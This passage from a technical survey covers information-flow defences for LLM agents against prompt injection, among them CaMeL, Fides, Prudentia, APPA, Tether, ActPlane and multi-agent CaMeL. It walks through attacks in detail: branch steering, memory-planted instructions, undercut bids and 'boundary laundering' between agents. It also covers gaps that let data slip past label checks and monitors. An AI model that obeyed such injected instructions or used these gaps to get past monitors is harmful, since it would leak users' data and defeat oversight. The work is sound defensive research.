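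Without that strict policy, CaMeL still guarantees a weaker property called control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the results that earlier tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it keeps to such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may select among the branches in the plan but can't add a new one. In the meeting task, Mallory can cause the agent to create an event, but can't make it forward Alice's mail, because no line of the plan does that. (The guarantee is for a single agent and can fail when CaMeL agents call one another.)

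How much this protects Alice depends on the plan. A plan without loops that asks k yes-or-no questions has at most 2ᵏ paths, so the meeting plan has two. But the definition also allows this plan:

```
repeat
  tool := quarantined("Which tool should run next?", emails)
  args := quarantined("Which arguments should it get?", emails)
  run(tool, args)
```

The program is fixed in advance and depends only on trusted input, so it satisfies control-flow integrity. Yet Mallory can choose every call, and only a policy on the calls or their arguments could stop her. A privileged model might write a program like this if Alice asked it to follow any instructions in her emails. Foerster and colleagues also require that the quarantined model not control any part of the control flow. That excludes this program but, strictly speaking, it also excludes the `if` in the meeting plan.

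In a branch steering attack, the attacker makes an agent follow a harmful branch of a legitimate plan. Agents that operate a screen are particularly at risk because their plans need many branches. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo had 3.7 branches on average, but those for computer tasks had 39.7, and a typical run left about half of the plan unused. These branches let the agent deal with pop-ups and failed clicks without showing the screen to the privileged model. They also give an attacker who controls part of the screen more opportunities to mislead the model that reads it.

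Policies on arguments are hard to apply here, because a click's coordinates don't show what the click will do. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen reader's answers against the page's underlying structure and against a second model. Branch steering still succeeded against both checks.

COBRA, the defence in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), limits what each branch of a plan may do. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, the privileged model writes the plan and specifies permissions and allowed values for each branch. When the program enters a branch, the system checks the actual web requests and tool calls against that branch's rules, and it withdraws the permissions when the program leaves. Suppose Alice tells the agent to buy an item if it costs at most $50. A seller could still trigger the purchase by displaying a false price that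 passes validation, but the agent could then do only what the rules for that branch allow.

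## Endorsement, declassification and human approval

Even with COBRA's rules in force, the price on a seller's page determines whether Alice's agent buys. A strict integrity policy forbids this, so no planner can do a data-dependent task like this without an exception. Confidentiality policies also need exceptions, because labels only become more restrictive as data is combined. Without one, an agent that finds a delivery address in a confidential contract could never tell Dana, the supplier, where to deliver.

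Taint-tracking systems let trusted code relabel data. Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted. Declassification relabels secret data as public or adds people to its reader set. Both weaken noninterference, because endorsement lets whoever wrote the data influence actions that require trusted input, and declassification lets the new readers learn whatever the released data reveals. Human approval instead leaves the labels unchanged and allows one call that they would otherwise block.

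### Who decides what is released

Suppose Alice asks her agent to answer Dana's question about the delivery address. The planner has a quarantined model write a reply using the contract and Dana's email. If Dana also asks in the email for the highest price Alice would accept, the reply may include it. The call that sends the reply is labeled T, because the planner chose it from Alice's request alone. The text of the reply is labeled U, because Dana's email helped determine which secrets went into it.

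Robust declassification requires that an attacker who can change untrusted data learn no more than one who only watches. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives a one-line violation, p := u × s, in which p is public, u is untrusted and s is secret. If u is 0, then p is 0 and a watcher learns nothing about s, but an attacker who sets u to 1 makes p equal to s and can read the secret.

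To prevent this, a system must require both the released data and the decision to release it to be trusted. Alice's agent can comply by having the quarantined model extract the address from the contract in a prompt that leaves out Dana's email. The address is then secret but trusted, and the agent may release it. The integrity policy from the planning loop enforces this requirement only if it checks the labels of both the outgoing text and the call.

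### Endorsing only what the sender could have known

Endorsement needs a matching rule. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes a sealed-bid auction in which one bidder, without seeing the rival's bid, submits that bid plus one. The auctioneer's program then endorses the result as the bidder's own bid.

An agent can make the same mistake when it collects quotes. Frank, another supplier, emails a quote of $10,000. Dana's email sets her price at one dollar below the lowest other quote. If a quarantined model reads both emails in one prompt, it may report Dana's price as $9,999. Endorsing that number would treat it as something Dana wrote, although it depends on Frank's quote, which she has never seen.

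Cecchetti and colleagues' rule, transparent endorsement, lets a system endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Reader sets can express this rule. Frank's email has the readers {Alice, Frank} and Dana's has {Alice, Dana}, so a price computed from both has only {Alice}. Because Dana isn't in that set, the system refuses to endorse the price. If the agent had used a separate prompt for each email, Dana's price would have had the readers {Alice, Dana}, and the model would have had no other quote to undercut.

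Nonmalleable information flow combines the two rules. Cecchetti and colleagues define it by comparing four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks. In the one-line program, the attacks are u = 0 and u = 1. The secrets 5 and 7 both give p = 0 when u is 0, but they give p = 5 and p = 7 when u is 1, so the attacker can tell them apart only with the second attack. As with noninterference, a monitor has to enforce stricter rules about labels instead of comparing runs.

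These rules also affect how much of a program a reviewer has to read. Developers have long assumed that if a type checker controls all other flows, they only need to examine the places where the program relabels data. Kanniwadi and Myers proved a version of this for a small imperative language. If their type checker accepts a program, an attacker who can interfere at any moment gains no advantage over one who can interact with the program only where it relabels data. The proof doesn't apply to an agent that relabels data at run time without such a checker.

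### Answers from a small set

Many proposed exceptions depend on the idea that a short answer can't carry a prompt injection. In the meeting task from the previous section, Fides can complete the job in five steps:

1. Read the three emails and store them in a variable.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and restrict its output to yes or no.
3. Show that answer to the planning model.
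4. If it is yes, ask the quarantined model to extract the event details into another variable.
5. Create the event from that variable.

The planning model has read one untrusted answer, which can take only two values. Costa and colleagues record both facts in a label that pairs a security label with a data type, so the answer in step 2 has the label (U, yes/no). They order types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then allow a consequential action based on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but reject one based on untrusted free text.

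A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and a choice among 16 options at most 4. If the planner asks k such questions, there are at most nᵏ sequences of answers, which carry at most k log₂ n bits. Ten answers with 16 options each can carry 40 bits, enough to select one of about 1.1 trillion sequences. With enough questions, the planner could extract a whole sentence one letter at a time.

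The labels in Fides don't keep count. The join of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no, so after forty such answers the label still describes one bit of capacity. A policy that wants to limit the total needs a separate counter. (The type also has to describe only the untrusted part of the conversation. If Alice's own request counted as free text, joining it with an untrusted yes would give untrusted free text, and the policy would block the event.)

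Even an accurate bit count doesn't bound the harm. Suppose the planner asks whether an invoice is genuine and pays $50,000 if the answer is yes. Mallory needs only one bit to get the money, while 40 bits that determine the order of items in a private summary can do little damage. A bit count is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that somebody would have to check. A developer can check both branches of a yes-or-no question and decide whether it would be acceptable for Mallory to choose between them, but nobody can check the trillion or so combinations that 40 bits allow.

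The count also omits the tool call's arguments. In the meeting task, one bit determines whether the agent creates an event, but the event details in step 5 are untrusted text of any length. Short answers also don't protect confidentiality when the secret is short. For example, a single bit can disclose whether the merger will go ahead.

Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. Those tests therefore don't show how well this exception works.

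### Marking the exception in the program

In Fides, an exception is a policy that accepts certain labels. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at a run can't tell whether a value got through as an intended exception or as a leak. In LLMbda, the program must instead call an operation, `endorse`, each time it relabels a value. In one of their examples, an agent asks a quarantined model to choose a tag for an incoming email and uses the tag as the subject of its reply. The sending tool requires a trusted subject, so the program endorses the tag first.

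The operation takes a target label and a value. With pc for the program-counter label, the result gets

integrity = integrity(pc) ⊔ integrity(target),
confidentiality = confidentiality(pc) ⊔ confidentiality(value).

Endorsement has no effect in untrusted code. If the model writes a program after reading Mallory's untrusted email, everything that program endorses stays untrusted. Endorsement also doesn't change a value's confidentiality, so endorsing a secret password leaves it secret.

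An earlier endorsement can defeat this protection. If the agent endorses Mallory's text and then asks a model to write code from it, the code runs as trusted and can endorse anything else. Garby and colleagues describe a wrapper that marks every endorsed value and refuses to endorse a marked value again. A second wrapper accepts only values from a fixed list, and has to work in a surprising order:

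```
copy := endorse(tag)
if copy in ["billing", "delivery", "general"] then copy else tag
```

The program endorses a copy of `tag` first and uses the copy only if it is on the list. If the program tested `tag` before endorsing it, the test would depend on untrusted data, and `endorse` has no effect inside an untrusted branch. Neither wrapper has a formal guarantee of its own yet.

Endorsements that appear in the code are easier to audit, but this helps only if someone audits them. In Randori, the planning model decides what to endorse before the program reads any untrusted data, so an attacker can't use that data to request an endorsement. However, an overly permissive planner can still endorse anything.

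### What endorsement cannot undo

Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data can't weaken secrecy in LLMbda. If two starting states differ only in their secrets, the probabilities of what an observer sees are compatible in both, in the sense defined earlier for runs that may not finish. The observer here sees all public data, trusted or not. The result holds whatever the untrusted data contains and whatever the program endorses, so Mallory can't turn a careless endorsement into a leak of Alice's secrets. This proof has also been checked in Lean.

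The theorem doesn't protect integrity, which the program gives up when it endorses untrusted data. If Alice tells the agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to endorse the account number in that file. The number doesn't come from a short list of options, so no useful bit limit applies, and an attacker who can edit the file can redirect the payment. Garby and colleagues argue that Alice's instruction to act on the file justifies trusting it. Without endorsement, their agent could not do such tasks.

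The theorem also allows Dana's undercutting bid. LLMbda's `endorse` doesn't check whether whoever supplied a value could have read it, so a program may endorse the $9,999. Dana then wins the contract unfairly, even though the number remains secret.

With the roles reversed, the same proof would show that releasing secrets can't weaken integrity in a language that has declassification instead of endorsement. If a language allowed both declassification and endorsement, the theorem would guarantee nothing, and the language would need a condition like nonmalleable information flow.

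### Asking the user

Alice can make the exception herself by approving a call that the policy would block. Coding agents commonly ask their users to approve every consequential action, and label checks can limit these requests to the calls that fail a policy. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations did not measure this benefit. Those evaluations counted a blocked call as a failed task and compared the result with an undefended agent, which in practice would have kept asking for permission.

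They describe autonomy as the share of consequential actions an agent can take without approval, and measure it in two ways. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that fail the policy. The approval load is the sum of v(τ) over all tasks the agent completes. The completion rate at k is the share of tasks it completes with v(τ) ≤ k. At k = 0, the agent has to finish without any approvals.

The Prudentia planner builds on Fides but tells the model about the policies. Each tool description states whether the tool is consequential or sends data out, and the model is given its context label. Before opening a variable, the model has to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards. This discourages the model from reading untrusted text that it could have passed along unread.

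Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a variable's contents when it opens the variable. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a consequential call. Endorsing the email takes one approval, whereas if the agent reads it without endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. When no consequential call will follow, the agent can read the email without asking.

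With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the AgentDojo results were:

| Planner | Approvals needed for completed tasks | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same planner, asks only if a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Most of the reduction in approvals came from label checks and hidden variables, which Fides already had. Prudentia's advantage was larger with o4-mini, where it needed 19.2 approvals and Fides needed 36.8. But Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%, and the approval load excludes failed tasks. A planner could lower its load by failing the tasks that need the most approvals, so the completion rate at zero approvals is the better measure.

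On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no approvals, while a planner without label checks needed between 1 and 3.65 per task on average. WASP has only two legitimate tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read what strangers have written.

An endorsement covers more than an approval. Alice can see the call she is approving, but when she endorses the to-do email, she accepts every action the model may take because of it, including any prompted by an eleventh item she didn't notice. For releasing data, Kolluri and colleagues have the user approve individual calls. They decided against a matching option to declassify data because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

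Endorsement in Prudentia can still lead to a leak, because the policy lets a tool send data whenever the context is trusted. If Alice endorses an email that contains an instruction to forward Bob's message to Mallory, the context stays trusted, and the forwarding call passes even though Mallory isn't a permitted reader. LLMbda's theorem doesn't apply here, because a tool that sends secrets whenever the context is trusted is declassifying them.

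### Approval fatigue

Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals without any attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request. For attacks, they assumed that the user would notice the attack and refuse the request. Real users may be less attentive, since users of Anthropic's coding agent rarely refuse a request.

Asking users for approval less often should help, but it doesn't necessarily make the remaining requests more informative. In the o4-mini test, Prudentia made 19.2 requests, all for legitimate actions. A user who has seen only false alarms has little reason to study the next request.

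Prudentia uses labels to determine when to ask Alice for approval, so Mallory can't prevent the request by manipulating the model. But the request may quote text that Mallory wrote, so she may still influence what Alice sees. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, but leave the design of such requests to future work. Even a clear request may not help if Alice can't judge its contents, for example when an account number copied from a forged invoice looks as plausible as the real one.

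### Acting after a refusal

Prudentia tries to plan around refusals. *APPA* concerns what an agent can do once one has happened. Its monitor works out which steps would make the blocked call permissible and reports them to the agent. There are four kinds:

- **An earlier action that the policy requires.** The agent may have to log a clearance ticket before it emails contract terms to a client.
- **A ruling on the call.** A person, a fixed rule or another model approves this exact call once, within limits that the developer has set.
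- **A registered transformation.** Trusted code removes the personal details from a staff record, and the cleaned version gets a less restrictive label.
- **A separate branch.** The agent reads the risky data in a temporary copy of its conversation and brings back only a restricted result.

*APPA* includes a proof that reading more data can never clear a failed check on trust or recipients, because each read either leaves the context label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. A model therefore cannot overcome such a refusal by looking for more information. It needs a ruling or a transformation, or should have used a branch before it read the data.

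A branch starts with its parent's label and conversation, so it can't declassify secrets the parent has already read. It might open a public bug report and return a ticket number and a severity from a fixed list. The system checks the answer's format and discards the branch's conversation, though this doesn't undo any emails the branch has sent. A malicious report can still make the branch return the wrong severity, so the developer has to decide whether to treat the answer as trusted.

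The monitor also checks a call against the data the tool will read, which closes the gap described earlier for tools that fetch data themselves. If a single tool would read a confidential ledger and email it to an outsider, *APPA* blocks the call before the tool opens the ledger.

On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office workflows, agents using *APPA* completed 88% to 90% of runs across three models, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Removing the suggested steps cut completion with GPT-5.6 Luna from 88% to 35%, and removing branches instead cut it to 56.5%. The researchers designed Bench-Corp to exercise these mechanisms, so a large drop was expected. On AgentThreatBench, which others developed, completion ranged from 64.2% to 76.7%, and again no attack succeeded.

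A ruling in *APPA* doesn't change any labels, so the next call has to pass the checks again. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly limits declassification by tying each release to one agent, one destination, one exact payload and the versions of the sources behind it. If Alice approves sending a report to Carol and somebody then edits the report, the approval no longer applies. *Agent libOS* doesn't claim noninterference, and the system can't control what Carol does with the report.

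Restoring a blocked call can also cancel the guarantee that the block provided. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks. The first blocks a call if it finds a recorded path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. The second checks whether the user's own request authorises the operation, its target and its cost. If Alice has authorised a payment of up to $500 to Dana, the second check can restore a payment that the first blocked because the amount came from Dana's invoice. The invoice then influences the payment, but the spending limit caps the damage, which a bit count can't do.

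Li and colleagues prove that their system keeps untrusted data away from unsafe effects along the paths it records, but only for a version that never restores calls in this way. That version might not be very useful. In their AgentDojo tests with the model Qwen-3.8-27B, the first check alone stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 13.6% of tasks. It completed 65.2% with both checks and restoration, and 64.6% with the second check alone, and no attack succeeded in either case.

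## Where labels are lost between models, memory, programs and agents

The proof for PACE covers only the paths the system records. The other guarantees have a similar condition, because a check can use a label only if it is still attached to the data when the data reaches the check. Labels are easiest to lose when data passes through a language model, into long-term memory, through an ordinary program or to another agent.

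### Finer labels for a model's output

Labeling a model's output with the join of all its input labels is sound, but once Alice's agent reads one email from Mallory, everything it writes afterward is labeled untrusted, even an answer that uses only Bob's email.

In 2024, Siddiqui and others proposed passing on only the labels of the inputs that influenced the output. Costa and colleagues mention one way to do this, which is to have the model answer again from those inputs alone. RTBAS, a 2025 system, applied the idea to agents by estimating which parts of the conversation the next tool call depends on.

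Removing Mallory's label is safer if the model answers again from Bob's email alone, because Mallory can then influence the answer only by affecting which inputs are selected. If the system keeps the original answer and just drops the label, any error in the estimate removes a label that should have stayed.

An attacker can easily cause such errors. Suppose the system tests each email by checking what the model would have done without it, and Mallory sends the same instruction from two addresses. When the system removes one email, the model still follows the other, so neither seems to matter and the system drops both labels. The join can't fail this way because it doesn't estimate which inputs mattered.

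### Reconstructing influence after the run

Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, use estimates of influence for auditing. Their tool, NeuroTaint, reads the log of a completed run and looks for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive tool calls. It builds a graph of the tool calls and memory operations, including those from earlier sessions. For each sensitive call, it then compares the arguments with every source that could have reached them, using four tests:

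1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source text.
2. It finds the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and reports a flow if this is at least 15% as long as the shorter text.
3. It compares the meanings of the two texts, using numerical representations called embeddings.
4. It repeats the comparison of meanings for short passages of the source, so that a long web page can't hide a brief instruction.

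If these tests find nothing, NeuroTaint asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral. This step is meant to detect implicit flows, which leave no trace in the arguments. The model's answer is a prediction, and its stated confidence is not a calibrated probability. The model also reads the original history, so an injection could be written to mislead it.

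Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content reaches or influences a sensitive call in half of the scenarios. They compared NeuroTaint with Fides:

| System | Flows found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| Fides | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flows that the system finds. It is a reasonable measure for an auditor but a poor one for a strict tracker. Most of Fides's false alarms came from runs where an agent read something untrusted and then made an unrelated sensitive call. A tracker that joins all labels is supposed to flag these runs.

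The 92 flows that Fides missed are more surprising, since the join shouldn't miss a flow within one session. Forty of them came from four frameworks in which Fides raised no alarms, which looks more like a problem with the test setup than a limit of label tracking. Others crossed a session boundary, where Fides had no surviving label to check.

NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. In ten of them, the source had been paraphrased repeatedly or stored in memory, so the call resembled it less. In the other three, the source had influenced the agent's choice of action. An auditor can tolerate a few such misses, but an attacker could word an injection to cause one.

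An audit also runs too late to prevent harm. If the agent has emailed Bob's message to Mallory, NeuroTaint can identify the email that caused the leak but can't recall the message. Running the same tests before each call would stop some attacks, but it would be another filter with an error rate. The audit is better suited to finding tools that need labels or policies, and it adds only a quarter of a second per run on average.

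### Labels that outlast a session

Many assistants remember things from one conversation to the next. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that exploits this. Mallory sends Alice an email with hidden instructions to forward any message in which Alice discusses her taxes. The agent reads the email and saves the instructions to memory. When the session ends, its context label disappears. Weeks later, Alice asks about her tax return, and the agent retrieves the instructions and puts them into its system prompt, which models are trained to trust more than tool results.

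Das and colleagues tested the attack on four kinds of memory, from a short list of saved facts to a searchable store of old conversations. They used an automated search to improve the malicious email for each kind. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs, even though the agent had completed 100 harmless sessions since reading the email.

Their strictest defence stores a label with each memory. In terms of trusted and untrusted data, it has four rules:

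1. A session becomes untrusted when the agent reads the inbox or retrieves an untrusted memory.
2. It stays untrusted until it ends.
3. Each new memory gets the label that the session has at that moment.
4. The agent can't call any tool that sends data out while the session is untrusted.

These rules stop the attack. The agent saved the instructions after reading Mallory's email, so rules 1 to 3 give them an untrusted label. Retrieving them in a later session makes that session untrusted too. Rule 4 requires a trusted session for sending email, so the agent can't send the email the instructions ask for.

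This theorem states a safety property, although Das and colleagues call it noninterference. No run may contain a send after an untrusted read or retrieval in the same session. A monitor can check this on a single run, and any violation occurs at a specific step that no later step can undo. The policy is essentially the two-state automaton for Alice's mailbox, plus labels in memory that put later sessions in the right state.

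A safety property can still imply noninterference, as the ban on public output after a secret read does. This one doesn't, because untrusted data can affect a later session without being retrieved. Mem0, one of the memory systems tested, resolves contradictions between new facts and old ones. Suppose it holds a trusted memory that Carol should get a copy of every order. Mallory writes that this is no longer necessary, and Mem0 deletes the memory. In the next session, Alice asks the agent to email an order to Dana. The agent retrieves nothing about Carol, the session remains trusted, and the order goes only to Dana.

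Carol would have received a copy if Mallory's email had been different. The run obeys all four rules, yet untrusted data has changed what the agent sent. The policy labels memories, so a deleted memory has no label. The assignment that never runs has the same problem, because the absence of a write carries information. The system could fix this by refusing deletions in untrusted sessions, or by replacing the deleted memory with an untrusted placeholder that the agent retrieves.

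Das and colleagues mention two further gaps. An agent might put untrusted content into a memory labelled as trusted, or use tool arguments as a covert channel to leak data. No attack succeeded against the policy in their tests. However, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the searchable store, average success on seven kinds of harmless task fell from 99% to 71% because the agent could no longer read the inbox and then send a reply.

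### Planning without reading the stored data

After an agent retrieves one untrusted memory, a session label restricts everything the agent does. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) instead labels stored values separately and doesn't show the values to the planning model.

Suppose Alice asks her agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. SPA stores the invoice with an untrusted label. On Tuesday the planner gets only the invoice's data format and a description that Monday's planner wrote before the agent fetched the invoice, so nothing in the invoice can inject an instruction into Tuesday's plan.

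Before any tool runs, the planner writes the whole plan, including a step to retrieve the invoice. SPA then checks the plan, joining the labels of the data each step uses with the labels of any conditions the step depends on. If the payment tool requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects the plan because the account number comes from the untrusted invoice.

The check covers both branches of every condition. In SPA's planning language, a plan can also assign each variable only once, and values assigned inside a branch can't be used outside it. A planner therefore can't write the program with `temp` and `note` that leaked a secret through a skipped assignment. But Mallory can still affect a later plan by making an earlier request fail. If her invoice has the wrong format, SPA stops Monday's request, and Tuesday's planner may find no stored invoice to pay.

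Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their own version, AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each task into several requests:

| Benchmark | Attack success without flow checks | Attack success with flow checks | Harmless tasks completed without flow checks | Harmless tasks completed with flow checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

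Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the flow checks had little left to prevent. Even when the researchers turned the checks off and showed stored values to the planner, attack success on AgentDojo-MQ rose only to 0.6%. This doesn't show that stored text is safe to read, because the attack in these tests targets the current request. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it only weakly tests injections that wait in memory. The drop in completed tasks is clearer and comes mainly from plans that pass untrusted tool results to tools that require trusted inputs.

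### What a shell command does with data

The soundness proof for the agent loop requires a complete list of what a tool may read and write. Nobody can make this list in advance for shell commands, since one short command can start a script that opens any file on the computer.

*Tether* describes a system that runs a command in isolation to find out what it does. The command works on a temporary copy of the file system while a monitor records its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open, read or write something. A proxy holds each network request. If the policy allows everything the command did, the monitor keeps the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

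System calls show that a process read `a.txt` and later wrote `b.txt`, but not what it computed in between. The process may have copied the file, used one word of it or ignored it. *Tether* treats all these cases as a flow from `a.txt` to `b.txt`.

For example, suppose an agent runs three commands:

1. It uploads a public status report to an outside website. The monitor allows this.
2. It copies a confidential list of servers over the report. The monitor allows this too, but the report now has the list's label.
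3. It runs the first command again. The monitor blocks the upload.

A filter that looked only at the commands' text would treat the first and third alike. The copy in step 2 changes the report's label but not the context label, because the model hasn't seen the list. The agent can therefore move confidential files around without restricting everything it does next. If a command prints a file's contents, those contents enter the conversation and the context label rises.

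The over-approximation causes some false alarms. A command that searches every file for a word also opens the secret ones, and the monitor then treats the agent as if it had learned their contents. In tests on two collections of recorded runs by coding agents, the monitor wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Only 17 of these blocks came from such reads of sensitive files. Another 50 came from the agent editing a protected file when the task hadn't asked it to, which a user might well want to block.

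### What *Tether*'s proofs cover

The policy language is embedded in Lean, and the proofs concern sequences of abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". Some proofs cover the language itself, showing for instance that adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal and that a refused action doesn't change any labels. Others prove seven invariants of the policy used in the tests, for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never reaches an outside host and that the agent can't gain administrator rights after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data.

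The proofs don't cover the step from system calls to abstract actions. If the monitor misses a system call that copies a file, the label is wrong and the policy can allow an upload that it should block. The researchers tested this step by generating random chains of file operations and carrying out each operation by a randomly chosen method, such as a copy command, a pipeline or a symbolic link. They compared the monitor's labels and decisions with the correct ones.

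The researchers also had a model try to get past the monitor. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the faults it exposed, such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file a second name. These faults were in how the monitor interpreted system calls, so a correct proof about abstract actions can't rule them out.

The published rules seem to leave another gap of this kind. When a process reads one file and then writes another, the monitor records a copy. The new file gets the old file's label and that of its folder, but not the context label. Suppose the model has read the merger file and runs a command that inserts "yes" into a copy of a public notice. The word comes from the command, so the new file may still count as public. The test policy would block an upload in the same session because it also checks the context label. A later session could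 upload the file if it kept the file labels but started with an empty context.

The monitor blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. That scope excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow, as well as background processes and databases, which a stricter policy can only block outright. The researchers refined their policy on runs from the benchmarks, so the false alarm rate may be higher on new tasks. *Tether* claims only safety properties and excludes implicit flows.

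### Tracking in the operating system's kernel

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the tracker inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The tracker labels processes, files and network addresses, and passes labels along when a process starts another process, reads or writes a file, or opens a connection. A process that reads a password file gets that file's label, and a rule can then stop the process from connecting to the internet.

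The monitor checks operations as they happen, so it needs no temporary file system, but it can't undo an earlier step. A rule can either block an operation in advance or kill the process after the operation has taken effect. Monitoring added 1.9% overhead when replaying an agent's actions and at most 8.4% when compiling the Linux kernel.

Labels in ActPlane only accumulate, so a long-running process can end up with too many restrictions. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which clears the inherited labels. This is safe only if the old process passes nothing protected to the new one. For example, if the old process includes a password in the command that starts the new one, the password arrives without its label.

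ActPlane lets agents write their own rules but doesn't let them weaken rules from the user or a parent agent. The researchers tested it on 190 recorded agent runs, using rules a model had translated from instructions in real software projects. They counted a result as correct if the agent finished a permitted action without interference, or corrected a forbidden one. ActPlane got 75.8% right and Fides 48.9%. Fides checks only tool calls, so it usually missed forbidden actions hidden inside scripts.

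This score measures more than tracking. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, and it missed some because the model had written the rules too narrowly. When the agent received no explanations of why the kernel had blocked an action, the score dropped to 53.7%, although the detection rate hardly changed.

### When one agent instructs another

A system can keep labels correctly inside each agent and still lose them between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all used CaMeL. A coordinator received the user's request to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. It asked a database agent for the applications, had its quarantined model summarise them, and passed the result to a notification agent:

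```
notify("Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary)
```

The database contained an injected instruction to email the applications to an outside address. Neither the coordinator's planning model nor the database agent's read it, so both kept to their plans. But the notification agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planning model read the coordinator's entire message as a trusted request and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker.

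Each agent had control-flow integrity, but the system as a whole didn't, because untrusted text from the database determined the notification agent's plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering. The coordinator's interpreter had labeled the summary as untrusted, but the message to the next agent didn't carry that label.

They also prove a general result about systems in which agents form a tree and each parent calls its children as tools. If the system has at least two agents and any tool returns untrusted data, the system doesn't have control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually. The proof assumes that the agents can do two ordinary things when asked:

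- An agent can call any of its tools and return the result.
- An agent can call one tool and then use the result in a call to any of its tools, including the same one again.

If the agent with the untrusted tool has a child, a request can make it call the tool and put the result into an instruction to the child. If it has no child, it must have a parent. The parent can ask it for the tool's result, then call it again with that result in the instruction. In both cases, untrusted data reaches a planning model as a trusted request.

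The theorem shows only that at least one request breaks the system. It also assumes that agents can send each other free text, so the proof wouldn't apply if the coordinator could choose only from a fixed list of instructions.

### A separate channel for data

The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into an instruction and a set of variables:

```
notify("Send the given text to Julie via Slack", {text: summary})
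```

The child's planning model reads only the instruction and never the variable's contents, though its program can fetch the variable when it runs. The interpreter prevents instructions from depending on any tool's output and keeps the labels on variables when they pass to another agent.

The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity. Each child now plans from trusted text alone, so replacing every call to a child with the child's own plan, all the way down the tree, gives a single plan for the whole system that depends only on trusted information. The second rule lets policies on tool calls work across agents. For example, a sending tool can still check who may read the summary.

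As with a single agent, untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. The current software also inherits CaMeL's failure to track assignments in branches that don't run. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction could therefore depend on a tool's output without the interpreter detecting it. Their argument for control-flow integrity depends on the first rule, so this version doesn't fully guarantee that integrity.

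They tested five models on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides each environment's tools among several agents. They used no policies on tool calls, so the results reflect only the control of plans:

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The 0.2% is nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs. All nine occurred with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro and involved boundary laundering. They are direct evidence of the gap, but they reveal little about how often an attacker could exploit it, because the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to cross between agents. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without any defence, so its results can't distinguish the three setups.

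On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The separate channel in Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points.

The argument covers only trees of agents that call one another directly. Agents that share a memory, leave messages in a queue or talk as equals have no single parent whose instructions they can trust. In these systems, labels would have to travel with every message and shared file, and each agent would need a rule for which senders may give it instructions.

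## Attacks stopped, tasks lost and attacks that no flow policy catches

A label that reaches every check can stop an attack, but it can also block a legitimate task. Researchers have measured both effects mainly on AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank account and a Slack workspace.

### How AgentDojo works

In AgentDojo, a user task is something a user might ask for, such as paying a bill, and an injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send the attacker money. The benchmark pairs every user task in an environment with every injection task in that environment. The banking environment has 16 user tasks and nine injection tasks, which gives 144 pairs, and the Slack environment has 21 and five, which gives 105.

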